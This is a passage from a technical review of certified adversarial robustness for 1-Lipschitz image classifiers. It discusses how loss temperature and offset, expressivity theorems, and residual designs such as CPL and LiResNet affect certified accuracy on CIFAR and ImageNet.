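Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, first converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the correct class leads each of the other K − 1 classes by m, this comes to

loss = log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)).

For m = 1, the loss is 1.46 with 10 classes and 3.62 with 100, compared with 2.30 and 4.61 for a network that gives every class the same score. A margin of 1 therefore removes only a small part of the loss when there are many classes. The correct class gets a probability of 23% with 10 classes and 2.7% with 100. Yet in a 1-Lipschitz network, the same margin certifies a radius of 0.71, five times the usual 36/255.

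A loss of 0.1 requires a margin of 4.4 with 10 classes and 6.8 with 100, whereas certification at radius 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20. Two images of different classes can both have a margin of 6.8 only if they are at least 9.7 apart.

A high loss would do little harm if training still concentrated on the images that most need improvement. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is that class's probability. With 100 classes, this magnitude is 0.973 for a certified image whose correct class leads all others by 1, and 0.996 for a misclassified image whose correct class trails all others by 1. The two images therefore affect training almost equally. If all scores were ten times larger, the magnitude would drop to 0.004 for the certified image and stay close to 1 for the misclassified one.

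### Temperature, offset and the Lipschitz constant

Dividing the scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, called a temperature, has exactly this effect. A second adjustment subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score during training, so that the class has to lead by more than ξ before it counts as ahead. With a temperature τ, the loss becomes

log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−(m − ξ)/τ)).

With 10 classes, τ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.2, the margin that certifies a radius of 36/255, the loss is 2.30 at a margin of 0.2, 0.37 at 0.5 and 0.003 at 1. An image therefore loses its influence on training soon after its margin passes 0.2. Prach and Lampert (2022) used a loss of this form, as did Béthune and co-workers (2022) in *Pay attention to your loss*.

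Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out that the temperature amounts to a choice of Lipschitz constant. Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ gives a network with constant 1/τ, and the limit on the two margins grows to √2 · d/τ. They trained one architecture, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with constants from 1 to 128. Some of their results, averaged over three runs, are:

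| Lipschitz constant | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Correct under attack at 0.5 (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 | −23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | −13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 | −3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | +1.5 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 | +5.5 |

The network with constant 1 underfits in the way the formula predicts. It classifies 63% of the images correctly but gives its predictions an average probability of only about 40%. Raising the constant to 4 adds 15 points of clean accuracy and 6 of certified accuracy. The gain in certified accuracy is more than twice the largest gain that any orthogonal network on CIFAR-10 got from added depth.

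Beyond that, clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls sharply. The network stops widening its margins too early, and dividing them by a larger constant makes the certified radii very small. The certificates also become looser. At constant 32, they cover 31% of the images at radius 0.14, although the network still classifies 42% of the images correctly under a standard suite of attacks at radius 0.5.

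The gain at a Lipschitz constant of 4 comes entirely from training, because rescaling a finished network, even to a constant of 1, changes neither its predictions nor its certified radii. Béthune and colleagues therefore argue that the loss, not the architecture, determines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Some published rankings of architectures support this. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that a large SLL network is 5.0 points behind LiResNet on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 but 4.2 points ahead at 108/255. When they put SLL layers into the LiResNet architecture and trained both versions with the same loss and the same additional generated images, SLL was about one point behind at both radii. The reversal disappeared, but the architecture and the data had changed along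 with the loss. AOL's lead over CPL at large radii may have a similar cause, since Prach and Lampert introduced AOL in the same paper as their loss.

### Choosing the scale by calibration

Chiron and colleagues developed LiST to avoid searching for the constant by trial and error. It relies on calibration, meaning that predictions made with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A common way to calibrate a finished network is to fit a temperature T on held-out images. LiST does this after every epoch and then divides the network's Lipschitz constant by T. This tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it if the network is underconfident.

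On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 from each of four starting values between 0.01 and 10, with a spread of less than 3% in the final values. Rescaling once after training would not have produced this value. For a network trained with constant 1, the best factor was only about 1.85, because that network had learned a much less accurate classifier.

The calibrated constant is far too large for certification. At 36/255, LiST's certified accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 62.1% for a fixed constant of 4. A second table lists 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting, and the reported spread of 1.8 points over three runs does not explain the difference. With an offset of 3, LiST reached 63.1% certified and 76.9% clean accuracy, which is about one point more certified accuracy and slightly more than one point less clean accuracy than with the fixed constant of 4. Chiron and colleagues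 acknowledge that calibration does not necessarily select the most robust network, and they recommend using the offset to improve robustness.

Their experiment with smaller training sets shows how strongly the scale can distort other comparisons. With 10,000 training images instead of 50,000, clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%, but certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%. The calibrated constant had also fallen from 35 to 16, closer to the range in which certificates are large, so the result doesn't show that less data makes a network more robust.

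### Freeing the last layer and rewarding the certificate

Singla and colleagues did not change the scale. They changed the last layer, which has one weight vector per class. In earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, these vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another. Turning one vector to improve its class's score therefore meant turning the others too, which could undo what the network had learned about their classes. With 100 classes, each vector has to stay perpendicular to 99 others.

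Their last-layer normalisation keeps each weight vector at length 1 but lets it point in any direction. The pairwise certificate, which divides the predicted class's lead over each other class by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, remains valid. Removing the length constraint as well gave worse certificates because the vectors grew longer and farther apart.

Last-layer normalisation hardly widens the output range. Perpendicular unit vectors are √2, or 1.414, apart, while 100 unit vectors that are all the same distance apart can be at most 1.421 apart, and 10 can be at most 1.491 apart. Normalisation still raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 4 points for most depths on CIFAR-100, but it brought no significant gain on CIFAR-10. The benefit must come mainly from the freedom to rotate the vectors.

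The second change by Singla and colleagues, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the loss, but only for correctly classified images. They first included misclassified images too, but the penalty on those was so strong that the certificates of the correct ones stayed small. They argued that once cross-entropy becomes small, it stops increasing margins even if the network could make them larger. This is nearly the opposite of the underfitting explanation, in which the loss stays too high. Both can be true at different scales, as the results for constants 1 and 32 show.

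### Spreading the effort over classes and images

GloRo training penalises a network's Lipschitz bound instead of fixing it, so it sets no output range in advance. Hu, Zou and colleagues found a different weakness in its loss. The artificial class ⊥ depends only on the closest competing class, which can change between epochs. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, it changed for more than 30% of images at each epoch, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Progress against one competing class could be lost as training shifted to another.

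Their EMMA loss (Efficient Margin Maximization) raises the scores of all rivals that trail the correct class before computing cross-entropy. Suppose the pairwise Lipschitz bound is 10, so that certification at 36/255 requires a lead of 1.41. EMMA adds 1.41 to a rival that trails by 3, but adds only 1 to a rival that trails by 1, making the two scores equal. It adds nothing to a rival that is ahead. The network therefore first has to classify an image correctly, and the required radius then grows with the radius it has already achieved, up to 36/255.

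Training has to treat the size of each addition as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, a rival class whose score EMMA has raised to match the correct class's would cancel out and contribute nothing to the gradient.

Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried adding the full amount to every rival from the start, but this did worse than EMMA overall. The model underfitted unless they weakened the data augmentation (random changes to the training images) or reduced the training radius. Those changes could lead to robust overfitting, in which certified accuracy on test images falls while the fit to the training images improves.

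They compared EMMA with TRADES, an earlier loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness, in networks with 12 blocks of 256 channels. The figures are certified accuracy at 36/255, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Plain network, TRADES | Plain network, EMMA | LiResNet, TRADES | LiResNet, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.8 (71.7) | 59.2 (72.5) | 66.2 (79.6) | 66.3 (80.4) |
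| CIFAR-100 | 34.0 (53.4) | 35.0 (50.6) | 37.3 (57.8) | 37.8 (54.2) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 26.6 (42.2) | 27.4 (40.0) | 28.8 (45.8) | 30.0 (43.6) |

Another table in the paper lists the last entry as 30.3% instead of 30.0%. The gain for LiResNet grows from 0.1 points with 10 classes to more than 1 point with 200, as expected from the argument about changing rivals. On the two datasets with more classes, EMMA also lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points. On CIFAR-10, replacing the plain network with LiResNet gained about 7 points under either loss.

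Lai and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz network's limited capacity sets a lower bound on its average margin loss over the training set. The lower bound is the error rate minus a term that grows with the network's capacity, and they bound that capacity by the Lipschitz constant times the average Euclidean norm of the images. This result is too loose to show that real networks run into the limit. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR image has a norm of about 28, which makes the lower bound negative for ordinary margins, while the loss can never be negative. The theorem motivates their loss but does not measure how much capacity is missing.

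They object to certificate regularisation because its reward switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified and never fades afterwards. Images with large margins go on using capacity that others need. Their logit annealing loss combines a temperature and an offset with an additional factor (1 − p)^β:

loss = −T(1 − p)^β · log p.

With its usual β of 5, logit annealing reduces the loss on an image to 3% of its ordinary value when the correct class has a probability of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with cross-entropy plus certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less with logit annealing than with the regulariser.

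In a LiResNet trained on ImageNet without generated images, switching to the logit annealing loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. Clean accuracy rose by half a point. On CIFAR-10, in the smaller of two networks built from BRO layers, the paper's own type of orthogonal layer, the loss raised certified accuracy by 0.8 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.0 points at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, it changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.1 points in both networks.

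### Loss and depth together

Singla and colleagues varied the training objective and the depth of their networks, which had 5 to 40 layers. The table lists how many percentage points of certified accuracy each change added to an otherwise identical SOC network. The regulariser columns compare networks that already had the Householder activation.

| Layers | Regulariser, CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Regulariser, CIFAR-10, 108/255 | Last-layer normalisation, CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
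|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 4.07 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 4.25 | 3.93 |
| 15 | 1.04 | 4.37 | 4.71 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 5.05 | 4.14 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 5.09 | 4.28 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 4.73 | 4.08 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 4.36 | 3.76 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 4.39 | 1.71 |

The regulariser helped about equally at every depth, adding 4.3 to 5.1 points of certified accuracy at 108/255 and about one point or less at 36/255. Between 15 and 40 layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell by 3.8 points without the regulariser and by 3.9 with it. Last-layer normalisation helped least in the deepest network, and neither change removed the decline with depth.

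This fits the derivation, since the limit on margins is the same for a 5-layer and a 40-layer network. A badly scaled loss can lower certified accuracy by several points at any depth, but that doesn't explain why a 40-layer network would do worse than a 15-layer one. It could explain why additional layers help so little, if the deeper networks have spare capacity that the loss prevents them from using. Training networks of several depths at several temperatures would test this. But Chiron and colleagues varied the constant on a single architecture, and Hu, Zou and colleagues compared EMMA with TRADES only at 12 blocks.

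Hu, Zou and colleagues trained networks of different depths with the EMMA loss. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of their plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and training failed to converge with 18. LiResNet, trained with the same loss, kept improving over the same range, so the difference between the two came from the residual connections.

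## Can a 1-Lipschitz network express the classifier it needs?

If better gradients and better losses leave certified accuracy well below clean accuracy, the networks may lack the capacity for the task. Networks built from layers with a constrained Lipschitz constant may be unable to express the right classifier at any size, or they may need to be far larger than the ones researchers train. Different theorems address these two possibilities, and many assume conditions that practical networks do not meet.

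### A 1-Lipschitz function for every boundary

1-Lipschitz functions can produce any boundary between two classes. Let F(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by ε changes F(x) by at most ε, so F is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the class. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune and colleagues prove that for any two-class classifier whose classes are closed sets, some 1-Lipschitz function makes the same predictions and has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. F also gives the best possible certificate, because |F(x)| is the exact distance from x to the nearest change of prediction. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers.

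With more than two classes, one such function per class is enough. Let each class's score be the signed distance to the edge of its region, positive inside and negative outside. An image inside its own region, at distance r from the edge, scores r for its class and at most −r for every other class, so its margin is at least 2r. A perturbation of size ε changes each score by at most ε, so the prediction holds for any ε below r, the full distance to the boundary.

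The constraint does not rule out a perfect fit to the training images either. Suppose each class's score is minus the distance from the input to the nearest training image of that class. If a training image is D away from the nearest one of another class, this function certifies it up to a radius of D/2. Certification at 36/255 then only requires that training images of different classes be more than 72/255 apart. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite work showing that correct and robust predictions on every image are achievable for many standard datasets. Their best network trained without generated data certified 66.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The distance-based function would classify new photographs poorly, because it gives each one the class of the closest training image in raw pixel values.

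### The absolute value as a test case

A suitable 1-Lipschitz function may exist even if no network made of constrained layers can compute it. The simplest example is the absolute value |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

An ordinary ReLU network can compute |x| with two hidden units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) each have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both by their norms makes the network compute |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

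Anil, Lucas and Grosse prove that changing the weights or depth cannot remove the problem. Their theorem covers networks whose weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1 and whose activations act on each value separately, are 1-Lipschitz and never decrease. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The theorem gives an exact form of the trade-off between gradient length and nonlinearity seen in ReLU networks in practice.

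MinMax avoids this because it can represent |x| with weight vectors of length 1. A first layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2). MinMax sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and an output layer with the same weights gives |x|.

ReLU also works inside a suitable residual block. With a single channel, W = −1 and no offset, the CPL formula becomes x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. For negative inputs, the skip connection contributes a slope of 1 and the branch a slope of −2, so the block reverses the sign of the gradient, while a plain ReLU layer would set it to zero.

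Anil, Lucas and Grosse tested how much this matters on problems with a known best answer. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in average value that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between them. The researchers chose pairs at a distance of exactly 1 for which the best function is a cone, then trained fully connected networks to make the difference as large as possible. The FullSort activation sorts a whole layer at once.

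| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four extra layers raised the MinMax result on 512 inputs by 0.16 but the ReLU result by only 0.03. Depth helped the gradient-preserving network here, and helped more when the input had more dimensions.

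ReLU's disadvantage is smaller in classification, which does not require a slope of 1 everywhere. Anil, Lucas and Grosse trained classifiers of handwritten digits with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The ReLU network's steepest slope on the training images was closer to 8, while the GroupSort network came much nearer to the limit. As they tightened the constraint on ReLU networks, more units were active for every image and so contributed no nonlinearity, reaching about 10% of units in the worst case.

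### Which networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function?

An approximation theorem shows that a family of networks can come as close as desired to every function in some class, provided that the networks can be as large as necessary. For 1-Lipschitz functions, the usual tool is a criterion that Anil, Lucas and Grosse call the Restricted Stone–Weierstrass Theorem. It applies to functions with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions:

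- The family contains the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members.
- For any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some member takes those values there.

MinMax networks seem well suited to the first condition, because one can run two networks side by side and sort their outputs. But stacking two weight matrices of spectral norm 1 vertically can give a matrix of spectral norm √2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse therefore instead require each row of the first matrix to have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix to add up to at most 1. Running networks side by side does not violate these limits. Under them, fully connected MinMax networks can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance.

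Most certified classifiers for Euclidean perturbations limit the spectral norm of every layer. Anil, Lucas and Grosse left open whether such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, but in their experiments they found none that the networks failed to approximate.

Murari and colleagues prove two results about residual networks with CPL-type blocks and ReLU. They first prove that these networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set if both width and depth can grow without limit. The theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not separately limit the first linear map, which turns the input into the network's channels, so the constraint is hard to enforce during training.

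The second theorem fixes the width at d + 3 for an input with d values and explicitly constrains every part of the network. In the proof, d channels carry a copy of the input through the whole network, two hold a pair of values to compare, and one stores an intermediate result. Linear maps added between the blocks use the stored input to compute the target function one flat piece at a time. Computing the maximum of n linear functions takes n − 1 blocks. For a CIFAR image, the width would be 3,075, and more complex functions would require more depth.

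Murari and colleagues write that their theory does not show that CPL networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function when the norm of the first linear map is limited to 1, as it is in practice. The first theorem therefore does not prove that the residual term in CPL and SLL is sufficient for expressivity, though Brau and colleagues read it as evidence for this. The second theorem does not have this gap, but it covers a new architecture that nobody used for the published certified accuracies.

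These theorems cover functions with one output, and Brau and colleagues list the general case with several outputs as unknown. Murari and colleagues prove a version for several outputs, but their approximating networks may not be 1-Lipschitz, which would invalidate the simple certificate. Classification doesn't need the general case, because a separate network can approximate the signed distance for each class. If each network's error is at most η, an image at distance r from the boundary still gets a certified radius of at least r − η. The fixed-width theorem therefore implies that networks with explicit constraints can certify any classifier on a bounded set of images to almost the full distance. For this architecture, the constraint itself doesn't exclude the right classifier, but the theorem doesn't limit how deep the networks must be.

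### Impossibility results in another norm

The strongest negative results concern perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to at most 1. The activations can be any 1-Lipschitz functions applied to each value separately.

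They prove that any such network, however large, has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input when approximating the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1. This bound is 0.25 for d = 2 and approaches 0.5 as d grows, which is the worst-case error of a network that always outputs 0.5. A related theorem covers simple logical tasks, such as detecting whether any of d binary inputs equals 1. For each task, there is a dataset on which some 1-Lipschitz function certifies every point at radius 1/2, but these networks cannot certify every point at a radius larger than 1/(2d).

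Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the limit on the weights. Gradient loss does not explain it, because the theorem also covers activations such as |x| that preserve the gradient's length. The maximum of a and b equals (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. Under the Euclidean limit, a network can compute this exactly with the rotations and the absolute value that make up MinMax. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the first layer can produce only (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. Adding the first to the absolute value of the second takes an output row of (1, 1), whose weights sum to 2, and halving that row to meet the limit of 1 halves the result. The impossibility theorem therefore does not carry over to Euclidean certificates.

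The impossibility theorem does not apply to MinMax networks, but under the ℓ∞ limit they need depth. Each layer compares values in pairs, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a network cannot approximate the maximum of d numbers if it has at most ⌈log₂ d⌉ layers. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, 12 layers are too few at any width. Some logical functions need a depth proportional to d. Yet deep MinMax networks are hard to train, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work in their setting used at most four layers.

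### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

The claim that the networks are too small rests mainly on a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). If a model with p parameters fits n noisy data points with d input values each, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

The argument compares the probability that one smooth function fits the labels with the number of functions the model can represent. On high-dimensional data of the kind the theorem assumes, a function with a small Lipschitz constant K takes nearly the same value at almost every point. The probability that any one such function fits random variation in the labels of n points is therefore only about e^(−nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/K²,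 which rearranges to the formula.

Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters are enough to fit n points. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The distance-based function described earlier also stores that many numbers, since it keeps every training image.

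The table sets the formula beside the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 that Hu, Zou and colleagues list for networks trained without generated data:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | √(nd/p) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, plain convolutional | 2 | 8.8 | 60.0 |
| LiResNet, 6 blocks of 128 channels | 5 | 5.5 | 64.4 |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks of 512 channels | 49 | 1.8 | 66.9 |
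| SLL, extra large | 236 | 0.8 | 65.8 |

Among the first three networks, certified accuracy rises as the formula's value falls, but it gains only 2.5 points when LiResNet grows tenfold. The SLL network has almost five times as many parameters as the larger LiResNet but lower certified accuracy, so parameter count alone does not determine certified accuracy.

The third column does not predict a network's actual Lipschitz constant, because the theorem omits constant and logarithmic factors and measures inputs on a scale where a typical point lies about 1 from the average. CIFAR colour values, scaled from 0 to 1, typically differ from their average by about 0.25, so a typical image lies about 14 from the average image. In pixel units, the 1.8 for the larger LiResNet becomes about 0.13, well below 1. The formula therefore does not show that 49 million parameters are too few for a 1-Lipschitz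 fit.

The theorem's other assumptions add to the uncertainty. It requires that the labels be partly unpredictable from the inputs, and that the model fit the training data more closely than this noise allows. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and a certified network that misclassifies a fifth of the test images need not fit any of those labels. The theorem also assumes that smooth functions are nearly constant over the data. Natural images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, which makes the effective d smaller.

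The scaling is more informative than the values. Halving the smallest possible Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters, either by doubling the width or by quadrupling the depth of the main stack. The formula gives no reason to prefer width or depth.

### Extra capacity for a tight certificate

A network can have a robust decision boundary and still fail to certify its robustness. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, argues that tight certificates require more capacity than the boundary does. In Hu, Zou and colleagues' summary of the argument, the network must also learn smooth level curves around the boundary. A level curve joins points with the same margin, and certificates are exact only if each curve stays at a constant distance from the boundary.

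A boundary with a corner shows why this takes a large network. Suppose class B occupies the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are negative or zero, and class A occupies the rest. The function max(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz and has the correct sign everywhere, with only two linear pieces. But at the point (1, 1) its value is 1, while the distance to class B is 1.41, so the certificate covers only 71% of the true distance. Around the corner, the points at distance 1 from class B form an arc, while the function's level curves are made of straight lines.

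Adding a third piece, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, raises the worst-case certificate to 92% of the true distance, and using five pieces with evenly spaced directions raises it to 98%. The extra pieces improve the certificate without changing the boundary. The certificate can fall further short in higher dimensions, because at a corner where d flat faces meet at right angles, the simplest function may certify only 1/√d of the true distance.

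ReLU and MinMax networks are piecewise linear, so they can only approximate curved level sets with flat pieces. Additional layers can multiply the number of pieces, so depth can help certified networks in a way that it doesn't help ordinary classifiers.

### Underfitting and the limits of existence theorems

Training results suggest that certified networks have too little usable capacity. Ordinary image classifiers with far fewer parameters than LiResNet's 49 million can fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) report that LiResNet's gains diminish beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and that even at this size it cannot overfit CIFAR-10. They find more generally that the leading Lipschitz-based methods tend to underfit. They suspect that the Lipschitz bound loosens as blocks are added, so training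 restricts very deep networks too strongly.

A network may underfit because it has too few parameters, or because a badly scaled loss stops it from using the parameters it has, as in the experiments by Chiron and colleagues with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Underfitting alone does not show which is the cause.

Training can also fail to find a function that the network is able to represent. Approximation theorems prove that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them. In the fixed-width proof by Murari and colleagues, the weights assign a specific task to each channel, and the proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find this arrangement from random initial weights. BCOP is an extreme example because its set of convolutions is disconnected, so some solutions are out of reach wherever training starts.

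Families of networks that are equally expressive in theory can behave very differently at a given size. Anil, Lucas and Grosse prove that MinMax and FullSort networks can represent the same functions, but a MinMax network may need many layers to reproduce one full sort. With three layers and 512 inputs, MinMax reached 0.72 on the cone problem and FullSort reached 1.00. On other problems, they found that FullSort was often harder to train.

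The linear residual block is the clearest example of a design that improves training without adding expressiveness. The block amounts to a single convolution, so a plain convolutional layer with the same filter size can represent every function the block can. The roughly 7 points of certified accuracy that these blocks added on CIFAR-10 therefore did not come from a richer set of functions. Hu, Zou and colleagues attribute the block's advantage to better gradient propagation and a helpful form of regularisation.

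## Which residual designs let added depth raise certified accuracy?

A deep certified network has to remain trainable, and its Lipschitz bound has to stay close to its true Lipschitz constant as it gets deeper. Networks built from the convex potential layer (CPL) or LiResNet's linear residual block train at depths where plain certified networks lose accuracy or fail to train. The extra depth raised their certified accuracy only slightly, and in LiResNet the gains stopped by about 30 blocks.

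### Why a CPL block cannot move two inputs apart

In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier and co-workers bound the CPL block by treating each residual block as a small step that moves the input point. If these steps never move two points farther apart, the network is 1-Lipschitz. Downhill steps on a convex (bowl-shaped) function have this property if they are short enough. The branch of a CPL block, Wᵀσ(Wx + b), is the gradient of such a function whenever the activation σ never decreases.

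Let Δ be the difference between two points and G the difference between the slopes at those points. A downhill step of size h changes the squared distance between the points by

−2h · (Δ·G) + h²‖G‖².

If the slope has a Lipschitz constant of at most M, convexity guarantees that Δ·G is at least ‖G‖²/M. The change in squared distance is then at most h(h − 2/M)‖G‖², which is never positive for h up to 2/M. For a CPL block, M is ‖W‖², so the factor 2/‖W‖² in its formula is the largest step that never increases distances. For example, the function x²/2 has slope x and M = 1, so a step of size 2 sends x to −x and preserves all distances, while a step of size 3 sends x to −2x and doubles them.

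The block can still shorten vectors. When all its units are active, it multiplies a right singular vector of W with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖². It therefore leaves singular vectors that W maps to zero unchanged, reverses the one that W stretches most without shortening it, and maps one that W stretches by about 71% of the maximum to zero. Meunier and colleagues show that linear CPL blocks cannot approximate some linear 1-Lipschitz maps, however many are stacked.

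### CPL networks from 20 to 1,000 layers

To test whether deep CPL networks can be trained, Meunier and colleagues built versions with 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 convolutional layers of 30 channels each. They used no batch normalisation, gradient clipping or other common stabilising techniques. All the networks trained, although the deepest took a few epochs to start learning. The extra depth did not improve clean accuracy. The experiment did not include certified accuracy, so it does not show whether the deeper networks certified more images.

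Their certified results come from four models, S to XL, which end in a stack of dense layers (layers that connect every input to every output). The accuracies are averages over three training runs:

| Model | Convolutional layers | Channels | Dense layers | Dense width | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 at 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-10 at 108/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
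| S | 20 | 45 | 7 | 2,048 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| M | 30 | 60 | 10 | 2,048 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| L | 50 | 90 | 10 | 4,096 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| XL | 70 | 120 | 15 | 4,096 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | 33.4 |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose with each increase in model size, by 2.1 points in total on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100, while the time per epoch rose from 22 to 163 seconds. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the gain was at most 0.8 points. An appendix table for the same four sizes lists XL at 32.4% at that radius, which would reduce the gain to 0.2 points.

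Larger CPL networks certify more images from S to XL, but the series doesn't show how much the added convolutional layers contribute, because the channels and dense layers grew too. Most of the parameters are in the dense layers. One dense layer of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, while all 70 convolutional layers of the XL model together have about 9 million if their filters are 3 × 3.

Meunier and colleagues write that orthogonal networks stop improving and then get worse as they gain layers, while CPL networks continue to improve. The decline of deep BCOP and SOC networks supports the claim about orthogonal networks. But the paper's tables include orthogonal SOC networks only at 10 and 20 layers, where certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising, from 62.0% to 62.7%. On CIFAR-100, CPL-XL reached 33.4%, below the 10-layer SOC network's 34.3%. The two designs were also trained with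 different losses and optimisers, because each did worse with the other's settings.

CPL's certificates may also understate its robustness more than orthogonal networks' certificates do. A CPL network with a certified accuracy of 63.1% on CIFAR-10 classified 71.3% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Under a simpler attack with radius 0.8, the small CPL model beat the 10-layer SOC network by more than 10 points, although their certified accuracies at 36/255 were almost equal. Meunier and colleagues suggest that the true Lipschitz constant of a CPL network is well below 1, which would make its certified radii too small, but they did not measure that constant.

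### Folding the skip into one convolution

LiResNet was motivated by the loose Lipschitz bound of the ordinary residual block. The activation between the branch's two convolutions prevents the skip connection and the branch from being combined into one linear map, so the simple bound is 1 plus the product of the convolutions' spectral norms.

That bound can be far above the true constant. For example, if a branch rotates every vector by 90 degrees and scales it by 0.3, adding the result to the input gives a vector √(1 + 0.09), or about 1.044, times as long as the input, whereas the quick bound is 1.3. Over 12 such blocks, the true constants multiply to 1.7 and the quick bounds to 23. A training loss that penalises the quick bound has to shrink all the branches, even though the blocks barely stretch their inputs.

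The linear residual block, x + Conv(x), allows an exact calculation:

1. Copying the input is also a convolution. Its weights are 1 at the centre of each 3 × 3 grid that links a channel to itself, and 0 everywhere else.
2. Adding two convolutions of the same size adds their weights. The whole block is therefore a single convolution, whose filter is the learned one with 1 added to those centre weights. In a block with 512 channels, this changes 512 of 2.36 million weights.
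3. The power method estimates the spectral norm of this folded convolution. Because the MinMax activation after the addition preserves length, this norm is the Lipschitz constant of the whole block.

The bound on each block is exact apart from the small error of the power method. But the overall bound is the product of the block bounds, which can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant.

### Scaling the branch

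The full LiResNet block has two more components:

y = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x).

L is the number of blocks, and β is a learned multiplier for each channel. The designers took these components from research on residual networks without normalisation layers. Neither prevents the folding, because both only multiply the learned weights before the 1s are added.

Scaling each branch by 1/√L limits how much the signal grows in a deep network. If each branch's output, before scaling, is as long as the signal and perpendicular to it, each block multiplies the signal's length by √(1 + 1/L). The length grows by a factor of 1.62 over 12 blocks and 1.64 over 36, so the growth hardly depends on depth.

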